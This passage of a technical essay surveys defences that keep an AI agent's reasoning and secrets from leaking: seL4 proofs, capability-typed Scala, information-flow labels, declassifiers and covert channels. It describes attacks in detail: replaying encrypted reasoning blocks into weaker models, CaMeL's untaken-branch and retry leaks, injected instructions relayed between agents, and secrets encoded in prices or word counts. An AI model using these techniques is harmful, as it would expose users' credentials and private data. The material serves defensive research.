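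A reference graph still needs a system that enforces it without mistakes. The strongest evidence that such a system can exist is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that manages memory, running programs and the messages between them). Programs on seL4 use capabilities to refer to everything the kernel manages. A program can make up an address, but the kernel rejects it unless the program holds a matching capability.

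Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), proved that the kernel enforces a form of intransitive noninterference, which means information can travel only along approved routes. Their proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, whereas earlier proofs of this kind covered hand-written models that might not match a kernel's code. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

A designer divides the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and decides which partitions may send information to which others. When the machine starts, one initial program holds all authority. It creates the partitions, gives each its capabilities and then destroys itself, and the proof applies from then on. Suppose two runs start with the same contents in a given partition, in every partition that may send information to it, directly or through others, and in the scheduler,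 which determines which partition runs next. By the theorem, the given partition's contents will still match after any number of steps, whatever the remaining partitions contain.

Under the threat model, all code that runs after start-up may be malicious, malicious programs may all cooperate with one another, and the attacker knows the kernel's code and how the designer has configured it.

The researchers proved the theorem for a simpler specification of the kernel, then extended it to the C code using an earlier proof that the code matches the specification. The security proof took about 51 person-months, and the earlier proof took about 25 person-years.

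The work also exposed ways to leak information that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability could learn whether another partition still holds one. To prevent this, the researchers keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary. No partition can reach the spare, so no partition can delete the last capability.

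Other leaks led to restrictions on how designers may use the kernel. Partitions can't pass capabilities to each other, which also rules out Boebert's attack. They can communicate through one-way notifications and shared memory but not through the kernel's usual two-way messages. Device drivers have to check repeatedly for new data because the kernel can't safely deliver interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention.

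The proof assumes that the compiler translates the C code correctly, that the processor behaves as its description says, and that the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It also assumes that no device uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware read and write memory without going through the processor. Murray and colleagues give an example of a leak that a wrong assumption could hide. If a new processor had extra registers that the kernel neither read nor cleared, one partition could leave secrets in them for the next, and the proof would still be formally valid.

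The proof does not cover hardware timing. Partitions share the processor's cache, and a partition can delay the next one by calling the kernel just before its own turn ends, which makes it overrun. Murray and colleagues argue that on modern commodity hardware designers can't fully eliminate timing channels and can at best reduce how much information they carry.

### What the proof would establish for an agent

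Suppose the firm puts the reasoning trace, the go-between and the tool runner in separate partitions on a machine running seL4. The trace's partition may send only to the go-between, the go-between may send to the tool runner, and the tool runner's replies return by the same route. If the assumptions hold, no kernel call, shared page of memory or leftover register gives the tool runner a direct route to the trace. This would be true even if the supplier had written the tool to steal the trace, so the firm would not need to examine the tool's code.

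The theorem does not limit what the go-between passes on, so the proof would hold even if the go-between forwarded the whole trace. The firm would have to verify the go-between program separately, which is feasible if the program accepts only 18 possible messages.

The 2013 proof also could not cover the machine that runs a large model. Such models run on many graphics processors or similar chips, which rely on DMA, and the proof assumes a computer with one processor and no DMA. The firm could therefore use seL4 for the software around the model but would have to trust the provider's servers. This is consistent with the assumption that the attacker doesn't control the model's machine, but it leaves that machine, where the trace originates, without a comparable proof.

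### Confining code that an agent writes

A kernel confines whole programs, but an agent can still leak a secret using only the permissions its program has. Suppose a sandbox lets a coding agent read private files and call a model on a company's servers. The agent can leak a file by reading it in one step and sending the text to the model in the next.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, address this with the programming language Scala 3. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. In most languages, a function's type states what kind of data it takes and returns. In this version of Scala, the type also lists the capabilities the function can use, such as a particular file or network connection. A function whose list is empty is pure, which means it can calculate a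 result but can't write a file, send a message or affect anything else.

The system, called TACIT, puts private data in a wrapper named Classified. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result comes back wrapped. If the agent writes a program that sends the contents over the network, the compiler rejects it because the function's type includes the network capability. When the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the real text on a separate screen channel and the agent sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". The agent can also ask a trusted local model to summarise a private document, and the summary stays wrapped.

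To test the design, the researchers gave agents a software project that contained a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks hidden in the project's files, some of which contained ready-made code for reading the secrets. In 11 further tests, the user asked for the secrets outright or falsely claimed authority to see them. The table shows how many trials revealed a secret.

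| Model | Type of trial | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hidden attack | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Hidden attack | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious user | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

In most of these tests, the wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, partly because the unprotected agent often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack. On a customer service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

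A comparison with CaMeL, the defence that labels data as the agent handles it, gave more mixed results. Both systems blocked nearly every attack on a standard benchmark, but their task completion rates differed. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

The trials found no leaks, but 131 per model can't rule out a rare failure. The stronger reason for confidence is that the compiler applies the same rule to every program, including those nobody tested. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of the type system, but Odersky and colleagues say they would still need a further argument to show that their restricted version of Scala has the promised properties. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or through any outside program the agent has permission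 to start.

TACIT treats the agent's model as a possible attacker and protects secrets from it, whereas isolation protects the model's reasoning from everyone else. The firm could still use TACIT to keep the price ceiling out of the reasoning trace, so that a seller who obtained the whole trace would not find it there. The ceiling would sit in a wrapper, and the agent would write a pure function that checks whether an offer exceeds the ceiling. The answer would also be wrapped, so a go-between with permission to open it would send the seller "accept" or "refuse".

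This protection would make the agent bargain less effectively, because it couldn't take the ceiling into account when planning its offers. It could hand the planning to a trusted local model allowed to see the ceiling, but that model may also write a reasoning trace, which the firm would have to protect.

### Encrypted traces and the confused deputy

The largest known failure to withhold reasoning came from the encrypted copies of it, or blocks, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave customers to send back with each request. Only the provider had the key. Having customers send the blocks back saved the provider from storing every conversation, but it left customers holding reasoning they had no authority to read.

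In tests in July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that the providers' services accepted blocks outside the conversations they came from. A customer could submit a block from an earlier session or a stranger's session, and often from a different model. Gemini models accepted one another's blocks, and the GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all the earlier GPT models tested. Claude models accepted one another's blocks except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 accepted.

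The strongest models were trained extensively not to disclose their reasoning, but cheaper models from the same companies had less of this training. An attacker could give a strong model's block to a weaker model and induce it to write out the contents. The researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text, but they could compare its length with the length the provider had reported. Panfilov and colleagues write in a summary of the work that, across 120 programming problems per model, between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the reported length.

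Many developers had published records of their agents' sessions without knowing what the blocks contained. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 182 credentials, including 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords from real users' sessions, as well as 367 items of personal data. Private information appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but in 4.9% of the sessions.

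Removing secrets from the visible text before publishing did not help, and could expose them further. When a user asked an agent to clean up a session, the model's hidden reasoning often listed the values it was about to remove. If the buying firm had published its agent's sessions, a seller could have searched them for the ceiling.

This is an example of a confused deputy, a component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy, who described a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not tell which of its permissions it was using for whom.

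Habitat Chronicles (2017) reports Hardy's advice as "don't separate designation from authority". The customer supplied a name and the compiler supplied the permission. If the customer had been required to hand over an open file, as the shell does for cat, the attack would have failed, because the customer couldn't have opened the billing file.

In the providers' case, the customer supplied a block and the service supplied the key. The service checked that the block was genuine, but not that the customer had a right to the reasoning inside. It then loaded the reasoning into a model and sent the customer the model's answer.

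The block can also be seen as a badly designed capability. Nobody could forge a block, each one identified a particular piece of reasoning, and anyone who had one could get a model to load that reasoning. The providers presumably meant it to carry only the right to continue a conversation. But a model that can continue from the reasoning can also repeat it, so in practice the block carried the right to read. Developers who published their sessions gave that right to everyone.

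### The fixes, and what they leave open

Panfilov and colleagues propose several changes, most of which tie a block to the circumstances in which the provider issued it.

| Change | What it prevents | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each block to a customer's account | Strangers using blocks they find | Customers can still try to extract reasoning from their own blocks |
| Tie it to its conversation and the block before it | Reusing a single block elsewhere | An attacker can replay a whole conversation in order |
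| Reject blocks from other models | Using a weaker model to disclose a stronger one's reasoning | Users can't carry reasoning over when they switch models |
| Retire the old keys | Decoding blocks that are already public | Customers can't properly resume old sessions |
| Store the reasoning on the provider's servers | Customers holding any copy of it | More storage and a more complicated service |

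Tying blocks to a conversation is difficult because customers have legitimate reasons to branch conversations and cut out old parts to save space. If each block depended on the exact text of everything before it, these operations would make valid blocks unusable. The researchers therefore suggest linking each block only to its session and the block immediately before it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reported in May 2026 that blocks worked outside their original context, and by his account the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the extraction, all of the providers acknowledged the report. By August the attacks no longer worked because the providers had tightened their checks, for example by making a block valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. People who published sessions before then should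 still assume that others have read the blocks.

These checks control who may ask a model to load a piece of reasoning. They can't stop the model from disclosing reasoning it has legitimately loaded, since it has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can be at most "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every attempt to extract it.

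In the reference graph, the provider's model is the model host, the one component that must hold both the trace and a channel to the outside. A chatbot's channel can carry any text, so its provider has to rely on training the model not to reveal its reasoning. The buying firm can do better, because a go-between that accepts only 18 different messages can't forward a trace, no matter how badly an attacker has misled the model. At about 4.2 bits per message, sending a one-page trace of 3,000 characters in 8-bit text would take more than 5,700 messages.

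## Information-flow control: tracking what reasoning influences

Capabilities determine which components can open the reasoning trace, but they don't track what those components do with the information. If the firm's overseer, which has permission to read the trace, writes "the agent will stop at $1,100" in a warning, no capability rule marks the warning as sensitive. Isolation therefore needs its second premise, that designers can track any information derived from the reasoning and release it only on purpose. Information-flow control is the standard method for this, and researchers have built several agents around it since 2025.

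### Labels and how they combine

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post for developers, describes the method in three steps. The software labels everything the agent reads. It gives each result the combined label of its inputs. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. More detailed schemes list the people who may read each item.

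Labels have an order, from less restrictive to more restrictive, and data may move only to places whose labels are at least as restrictive as its own. Public data may enter a secret file, but secret data may not enter a public one. When a result draws on two sources, it gets their join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels in which every pair has a join is called a join-semilattice, and papers on the subject usually just say "lattice". For example:

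(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

When labels are lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

### One price ceiling in an agent loop

Suppose Ana runs purchasing at the firm, Ben runs finance and Carla sells the licence. Ana tells the agent to buy it. The agent reads an internal memo that gives the $1,100 ceiling, then reads an email from Carla asking for $1,000, and drafts a reply. The software keeps one label for the whole conversation.

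| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives her instruction | Anyone, trusted | Anyone, trusted |
| The agent reads the memo | Ana and Ben, trusted | Ana and Ben, trusted |
| The agent reads Carla's email | Ana and Carla, untrusted | Ana, untrusted |
| The model drafts "We accept $1,000" | Ana, untrusted | Ana, untrusted |
| The agent tries to send the draft to Carla | – | Carla is not a permitted reader, so the check fails |

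The draft does reveal that the memo's ceiling is at least $1,000, but a reply that only thanked Carla for her email would fail the same check. The software can't determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's words, so it treats all of them as influences. This causes over-labelling, where data carries a stricter label than its content requires.

A second common rule is that untrusted data must not influence consequential actions such as payments. Under that rule the agent couldn't pay Carla either, because her email might contain instructions meant for the agent.

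### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces over-labelling by keeping some data away from the model. Its planner is a program that decides, after each message, whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents, so the conversation keeps its existing label.

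This is enough for a task like "send my last three emails to a colleague", because the model doesn't need to read the emails. For other tasks, FIDES can send a variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The planner can restrict this model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. For example, the agent can find out whether an email contains a meeting request while the rest of the email stays hidden. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and reject free text from the same email.

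Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, which exclude attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
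| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack on either planner. Hiding data let FIDES complete more tasks with the checks on, about 8 percentage points more than the basic planner on average. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, that lead roughly doubled. These tests hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret, and they didn't use the restricted answers.

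FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any given sequence of steps the agent might take, the data written to public places does not depend on the secrets. It does not cover what an observer learns from which sequence the agent took. For example, an agent that calls "accept" when an offer is under its secret ceiling and "refuse" otherwise satisfies explicit secrecy, although each call reveals something about the ceiling.

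Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would in effect forbid the agent to use any publicly visible tool once it had read a secret. Isolation makes a similar concession by letting actions depend on reasoning, but the firm would limit those actions to a short list. Explicit secrecy has no such limit, so a program could read a secret bit by bit, call one tool for each 1 and another for each 0, and reveal the whole secret without copying any of it.

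### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) also uses two models, but the first one finishes its plan before the agent reads any outside data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. A separate, quarantined model reads emails, web pages and documents when the program asks it to, and returns values that the planning model never sees. Instructions hidden in that material can affect those values and the choice between branches already in the program, but they can't add a new step.

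A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL calls these records "capabilities", but they are labels, not references that grant access.) Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' records against that tool's policy. A policy for email might forbid sending text derived from a private file to anyone who couldn't open the file.

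Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak secrets past these checks. The first uses a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above some threshold. If the program sends an email only when it is, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. The attacker can get around this with two variables, A and B, which both start out true and public.

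| Instruction | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, set A to false | A becomes false and secret | Skipped, so A stays true and public |
| If A is true, set B to false | Skipped, so B stays true and public | B becomes false and stays public |
| If B is true, send the email | Email sent | No email |

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to B, so B keeps its public label even though the skip depends on a secret. B therefore passes the final check, and the email is sent. J. S. Fenton described the underlying trick in 1974, and programmers have rediscovered it since.

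The second leak is the retry loop described earlier, which lets an attacker repeat a one-bit leak. The loop is ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter, so it doesn't carry labels from one attempt to the next. Four well-chosen attempts would be enough to identify the firm's ceiling among 16 possible values.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. A coordinator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The first two agents treated an instruction that an attacker had put in the database as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.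 When the researchers sent untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that preserved the values' labels, 0.0% of attacks in their benchmark succeeded, compared with 0.2% for separate CaMeL agents and 12.9% without CaMeL.

The attack concerns trust, but the same gap could also leak reasoning. If an overseer's summary of a trace reaches another agent as plain text, the summary no longer carries its secrecy label.

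### LLMbda: a proof for every program in the language

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. Every value carries a label and every operation passes labels on, including those that send text to a model, receive its answer and run code it has written. The conversation has a label too. If a program reaches a point that depends on a secret and then tries to add to a public conversation, the interpreter stops it. This prevents the untaken-branch leak, because the run that would have changed public data can't continue.

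Their main theorem is a termination-insensitive form of probabilistic noninterference, and it covers every program in the language. Suppose two runs start from inputs that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each visible outcome in the two runs, and let div(μ) and div(ν) be the probabilities that the runs never finish. Then:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

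The sum is over all visible outcomes q. If a program fails to finish in 3% of runs regardless of the secret, changing the secret can change the probability of any visible outcome by at most 3 percentage points. If the program always finishes, changing the secret does not affect these probabilities.

The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem. The interpreter that calls the model is the same program that the theorem describes, so there is no unproved translation between the proof and the software. The guarantee still depends on a developer labeling the data sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools, and the theorem doesn't cover events the language doesn't represent.

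LLMbda lets a program endorse data, or relabel it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't turn a secret into public data, whatever an attacker does with the untrusted inputs. To avoid CaMeL's unlabelled retry loop, the test agent, Randori, practises its plan in a simulated environment until the plan works, then runs it in the real one.

Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, while CaMeL completed 66.7% without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. Two attacks on Randori succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both targeted the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file in advance. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind, and completion with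 Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

The count of 1,296 overstates how thoroughly the labels were tested, because only 47 of the 144 pairings of task and attack tested the label checks. In the other 97, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the honest task would never use, so planning ahead was enough to defeat it.

### Secret reasoning as an assumption

These systems protect users' data and accounts against instructions hidden in what the agent reads. They don't try to keep the agent's reasoning from its environment. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe the model's inputs or outputs, though attackers can tamper with data that tools fetch and see the effects of some tool calls. This setup assumes that the model's reasoning is secret, so the good results of FIDES provide no evidence that designers can keep it secret.

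These systems' labeling rules would also leave many reasoning traces unprotected. FIDES gives a model's response the join of the labels on the messages and tool descriptions the model received, while LLMbda gives it the conversation's label. If the agent has read only public price lists, its response is labeled public, even if the model has worked out a fallback plan that the firm would never tell Carla. A program that forwarded the response to her, reasoning included, would break no rule and would satisfy LLMbda's theorem. McLean's objection to the 1982 definition of noninterference also applies here, because the secret arises inside the system and no input label covers it.

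### Labelling the reasoning itself

The firm can fix this by giving the trace its own label as soon as the model writes it. This label allows only the model host and the overseer to read the trace, whatever the model had read beforehand. Under the ordinary rule for joining labels, anything derived from the trace then has the same label or a stricter one.

That includes every action, because an agent uses its reasoning to choose its actions. Once the model has written its first thought, the checks block all messages to Carla. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion", in which so much data carries the strictest label that labels no longer distinguish anything. Here, every action after the first thought carries that label by design, so "We accept $1,000" is labeled the same as a message with the whole trace pasted into it.

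Strict label checks can prevent agents from completing useful tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checked each plan completely before running any of it. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because useful plans often have to act on outside data. A buying agent would complete no tasks if its trace were labeled secret and nothing could remove that label. It therefore needs a declassifier, a trusted component that may remove the secrecy label from a particular message.

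The second premise is partly sound. In this design, labels still ensure that no message reaches Carla without passing through the declassifier, provided that every route out of the system checks them. They also stay attached to copies. If the overseer quotes the trace in a warning and the warning enters a log, the log inherits the label, and an outside log-analysis supplier can't receive it until somebody approves the release.

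The harder part is releasing information "only on purpose". Microsoft's post gives an example policy for a tool that posts messages to a group chat. The tool may send a message if no untrusted data has influenced the agent, or if every member of the group is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, a person has to decide. The first condition stops attackers from triggering a release. But a negotiating agent can't meet it after its first message, because by then it has always read something from the other side. It can't meet the second condition either, because the other side is never allowed to read the trace. Ana would therefore have to approve nearly every message, and the firm would gain little from using an agent.

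### What a declassifier can let through

An automatic declassifier has to work in conversations that the seller has influenced, so its safety depends on how little it lets out. The table compares four designs for the buying agent. Each figure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages that design could let out.

| Declassifier | Most that one message can carry | What the agent gives up |
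|---|---|---|
| A choice among four prepared offers | 2 bits | Any offer not prepared in advance |
| The list of 18 actions | 4.2 bits | Questions, explanations and unusual deals |
| A form with a price to the cent, up to $1,600 | 17.3 bits | Free text |
| A second model that approves free text | No useful fixed limit | Whatever the model wrongly blocks |

**Fixed message formats.** A fixed format can remove a lot of information that the recipient doesn't need. *MNC* (2026) proposes a protocol that gives messages between agents fixed types. In its example, an agent knows why its user is unavailable, but the colleague arranging the meeting needs only one time that works. The protocol lets the agent send the time and leave out the reason.

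The fewer values a format's fields allow, the more it also limits deliberate leaks. The form in the table allows far more values than the list of 18 actions, so a misled model could put other information in the cents. A counteroffer of $900.11 might be a reasonable price, but the seller could also learn from the 11 cents that the ceiling is $1,100. Rounding to the nearest $100 prevents this and costs the firm very little.

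When an agent has to read something risky, *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) starts a temporary copy of the agent to read it, accepts only an answer in a fixed format, and then discards the copy. The main agent's label doesn't change. In tests on security and business tasks, agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work, and none of the attacks in 1,320 protected runs succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a fixed format doesn't guarantee a true answer, so a compromised copy can still choose a permitted answer that is false. Such a copy could also leak a secret by choosing a permitted answer that reveals it.

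**Small sets of actions.** The go-between's list of permitted messages is one such set. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts the limit slightly higher, at log2(|D| + 1) bits per message, where |D| is the number of permitted messages and the added 1 presumably stands for a rejection. For the buying agent, that is log2 19, or about 4.25 bits.

*L3M* (2026) goes further by moving most of the work outside the secret part. A private agent gives a public agent a short brief. The public agent does its research in the open and returns a menu of N options, and the private agent picks one. The pick carries at most log2 N bits, however many secrets the private agent has read. In the firm's case, the public agent wouldn't know the ceiling, so it could talk to Carla at length about seats, support and renewal dates. But when haggling, it might also reject a deal that the firm would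 have welcomed or spend time on one the firm can't afford.

*L3M* also keeps a running total of the secret data each agent has read, because nobody can tell afterwards which words of the output came from which input. An agent that has read 64 secret bytes and then sends two 50-byte messages can have leaked at most 64 bytes. This limit is useful for an agent that reads one line of a payroll file and then writes long reports. It doesn't help with the price ceiling, which is only 4 bits long, because a limit equal to the size of the secret allows all of it to leak.

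Fixed lists don't suit an assistant that has to write ordinary emails. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a declassifier for that case, called FlowSeal. It intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When the text might contain protected records, a separate model compares the text with those records and decides whether it discloses them. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't prompt it directly.

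The tests of FlowSeal used attackers who never ask for a secret outright. In one attack, the attacker shares a document with a section for the agent to fill in, and the agent writes a patient's diagnosis there as if this were ordinary teamwork. This attack leaked 52.2% of the protected items with a strong existing defence and 0.5% with FlowSeal. In another, the attacker mixes real and invented records and asks the agent to tidy them up. The agent refuses to delete the real records, which reveals which ones they are. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal cut leaks from this attack from 34.7% to 0%. Across all the tests, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

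This is a small sacrifice for keeping free text, but the tests assumed an honest agent and excluded injected instructions. A seller who can mislead the buying agent's model can make it encode the ceiling in a form the judge won't recognise, such as the number of words in each sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to model judges in general because they have no precise specification of what to block, so nobody can prove that they block it. A judge also can't settle some cases by reading the text, because a counteroffer of $1,100 looks the same whether it is a sensible price or the ceiling sent as a signal.

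The list is the better choice for a secret as short as a price ceiling, and the firm can recover some of what it loses by adding a few standard questions about licence terms. A judge makes more sense for a long trace, where the main danger is that an honest model accidentally copies out a passage.

### Measuring influence in degrees

Over-labelling would be less of a problem if software could determine how much each input had influenced a message. A reply that the memo had not influenced could then go out without the memo's label. Influence is harder to track in a language model than in an ordinary program, where an analyst can follow each value from one line to the next, because the model reads all its inputs as one stream and mixes them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may paraphrase or translate a text, use it only to choose its next step, or act on it in a later session.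 Standard tracking methods look for copied values and explicit branches, and miss these effects.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure the flow inside the model. GIF, the method Štorek and colleagues proposed, makes small random changes to the numbers that represent one part of the prompt and estimates how much the model's next word reveals about them. If U is the random change, τ its size (strictly, its variance) and Y the next word fragment, then:

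I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ)

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so GIF doesn't underestimate the flow for very small changes. Lean checked this proof too. In tests on injected instructions and privacy leaks, GIF missed very few harmful flows. Combined with a small model as judge, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 alone, and the judge cost at least 81 times less to run. Measurements on a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which matters because customers can't look inside commercial models.

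The guarantee covers only small changes, but a secret can determine an action that small changes to the secret would not affect. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that measures of this kind contain a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. Suppose the agent's ceiling is $1,100 and Carla asks for $1,500. The model is 99.9% sure that it should refuse, and a tiny change to the ceiling leaves it just as sure. The factor is 0.001, so the measured flow is close to zero, although the ceiling determined the answer. Such confidence is common. Xu and colleagues found that for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, the alternatives had a combined probability below 1%.

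Another approach is to delete one part of the prompt and check whether the output changes. This fails when the same information appears twice. If the ceiling is in both the memo and the trace, deleting only one of them doesn't change the output. The deletion test scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on duplicated content, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

Sightline instead uses the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. Xu and colleagues proved that small changes to an input can't affect the output if that input gets no attention. But models give every input at least a little attention, and one that gets very little can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model really used an input, and sets its threshold so that it misses about 1%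 of true flows. At that setting, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels.

That would make systems like FIDES noticeably less restrictive. But the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the examples, and an attacker who controls part of the conversation can look for calls that don't. Accurate measurement would also help less once the firm has labelled the trace secret, because the trace influences most of what the agent does. The firm could use the measurements to flag messages that seem to carry an unusual amount of the trace and send those to Ana. It would still need the list of permitted messages because, unlike the measurements, the limit of 4.2 bits holds for any model and any attacker.

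## Leakage through timing, message size and the answers themselves

A program that has no capability for the reasoning trace, and receives nothing labelled secret, can still measure how long the agent takes to reply and how heavily it loads a shared processor. The case for isolation assumes, as its third premise, that designers can close such channels or limit the information they carry. Closing some of them adds almost no overhead, while closing others requires slower replies or idle hardware.

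### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The paper sorts the possible leaks into three kinds.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program writes the data to a file its owner can open | The trace goes into a log the seller can open |
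| Legitimate | The program encodes the data in its bill | The agent encodes its ceiling in a counteroffer |
| Covert | The program varies its load on the machine, and another program measures the slowdown | Another customer's program measures how hard the model is working |

Storage channels can be hard to spot. Some operating systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A confined program that can only read the file can therefore signal a 1 by keeping it open and a 0 by closing it. Its owner's program receives the signal by trying to open the file for writing. The operating system can block this channel by giving the reader a private copy whenever another program tries to open the file for writing.

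When AI services charge for hidden reasoning by the token, their bills are a close counterpart to Lampson's. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used reported token counts to estimate that GPT-5 mini's hidden traces averaged about 3,200 tokens. The buying firm receives this bill, so the seller would see the count only if the firm passed it on.

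To stop leaks through bills, Lampson proposed that the customer work out the amount in advance, as with a purchase order. He applied the same principle to covert channels: the customer specifies how the program will appear to use the machine, and the operating system makes its visible behavior match by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Because this could waste a lot of machine time, he suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less wasteful alternative. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

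Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. But closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", in a passage summarised in Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but users can also tell the time outside the system, as when a seller times the agent's replies with a wristwatch.

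Even storage channels were more complicated than Lipner suggested. He had discussed a rule that gives each new file the highest classification of anything its creator has read. Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that this rule can itself create a channel, because a file's label then depends on what its creator has read.

More generally, when two programs share a resource and one sometimes has to wait because of the other, the wait is a channel, according to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the operating system Multics. When the shared resource is the processor, the system can close this channel only by allotting processor time in advance, which wastes time whenever a program has nothing to do. Adding noise doesn't close the channel, because a sender can still get a message through by repeating or encoding it.

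### What encrypted traffic reveals

Many AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a small fixed amount. Anyone watching the connection can therefore see the size of each packet and the time between packets.

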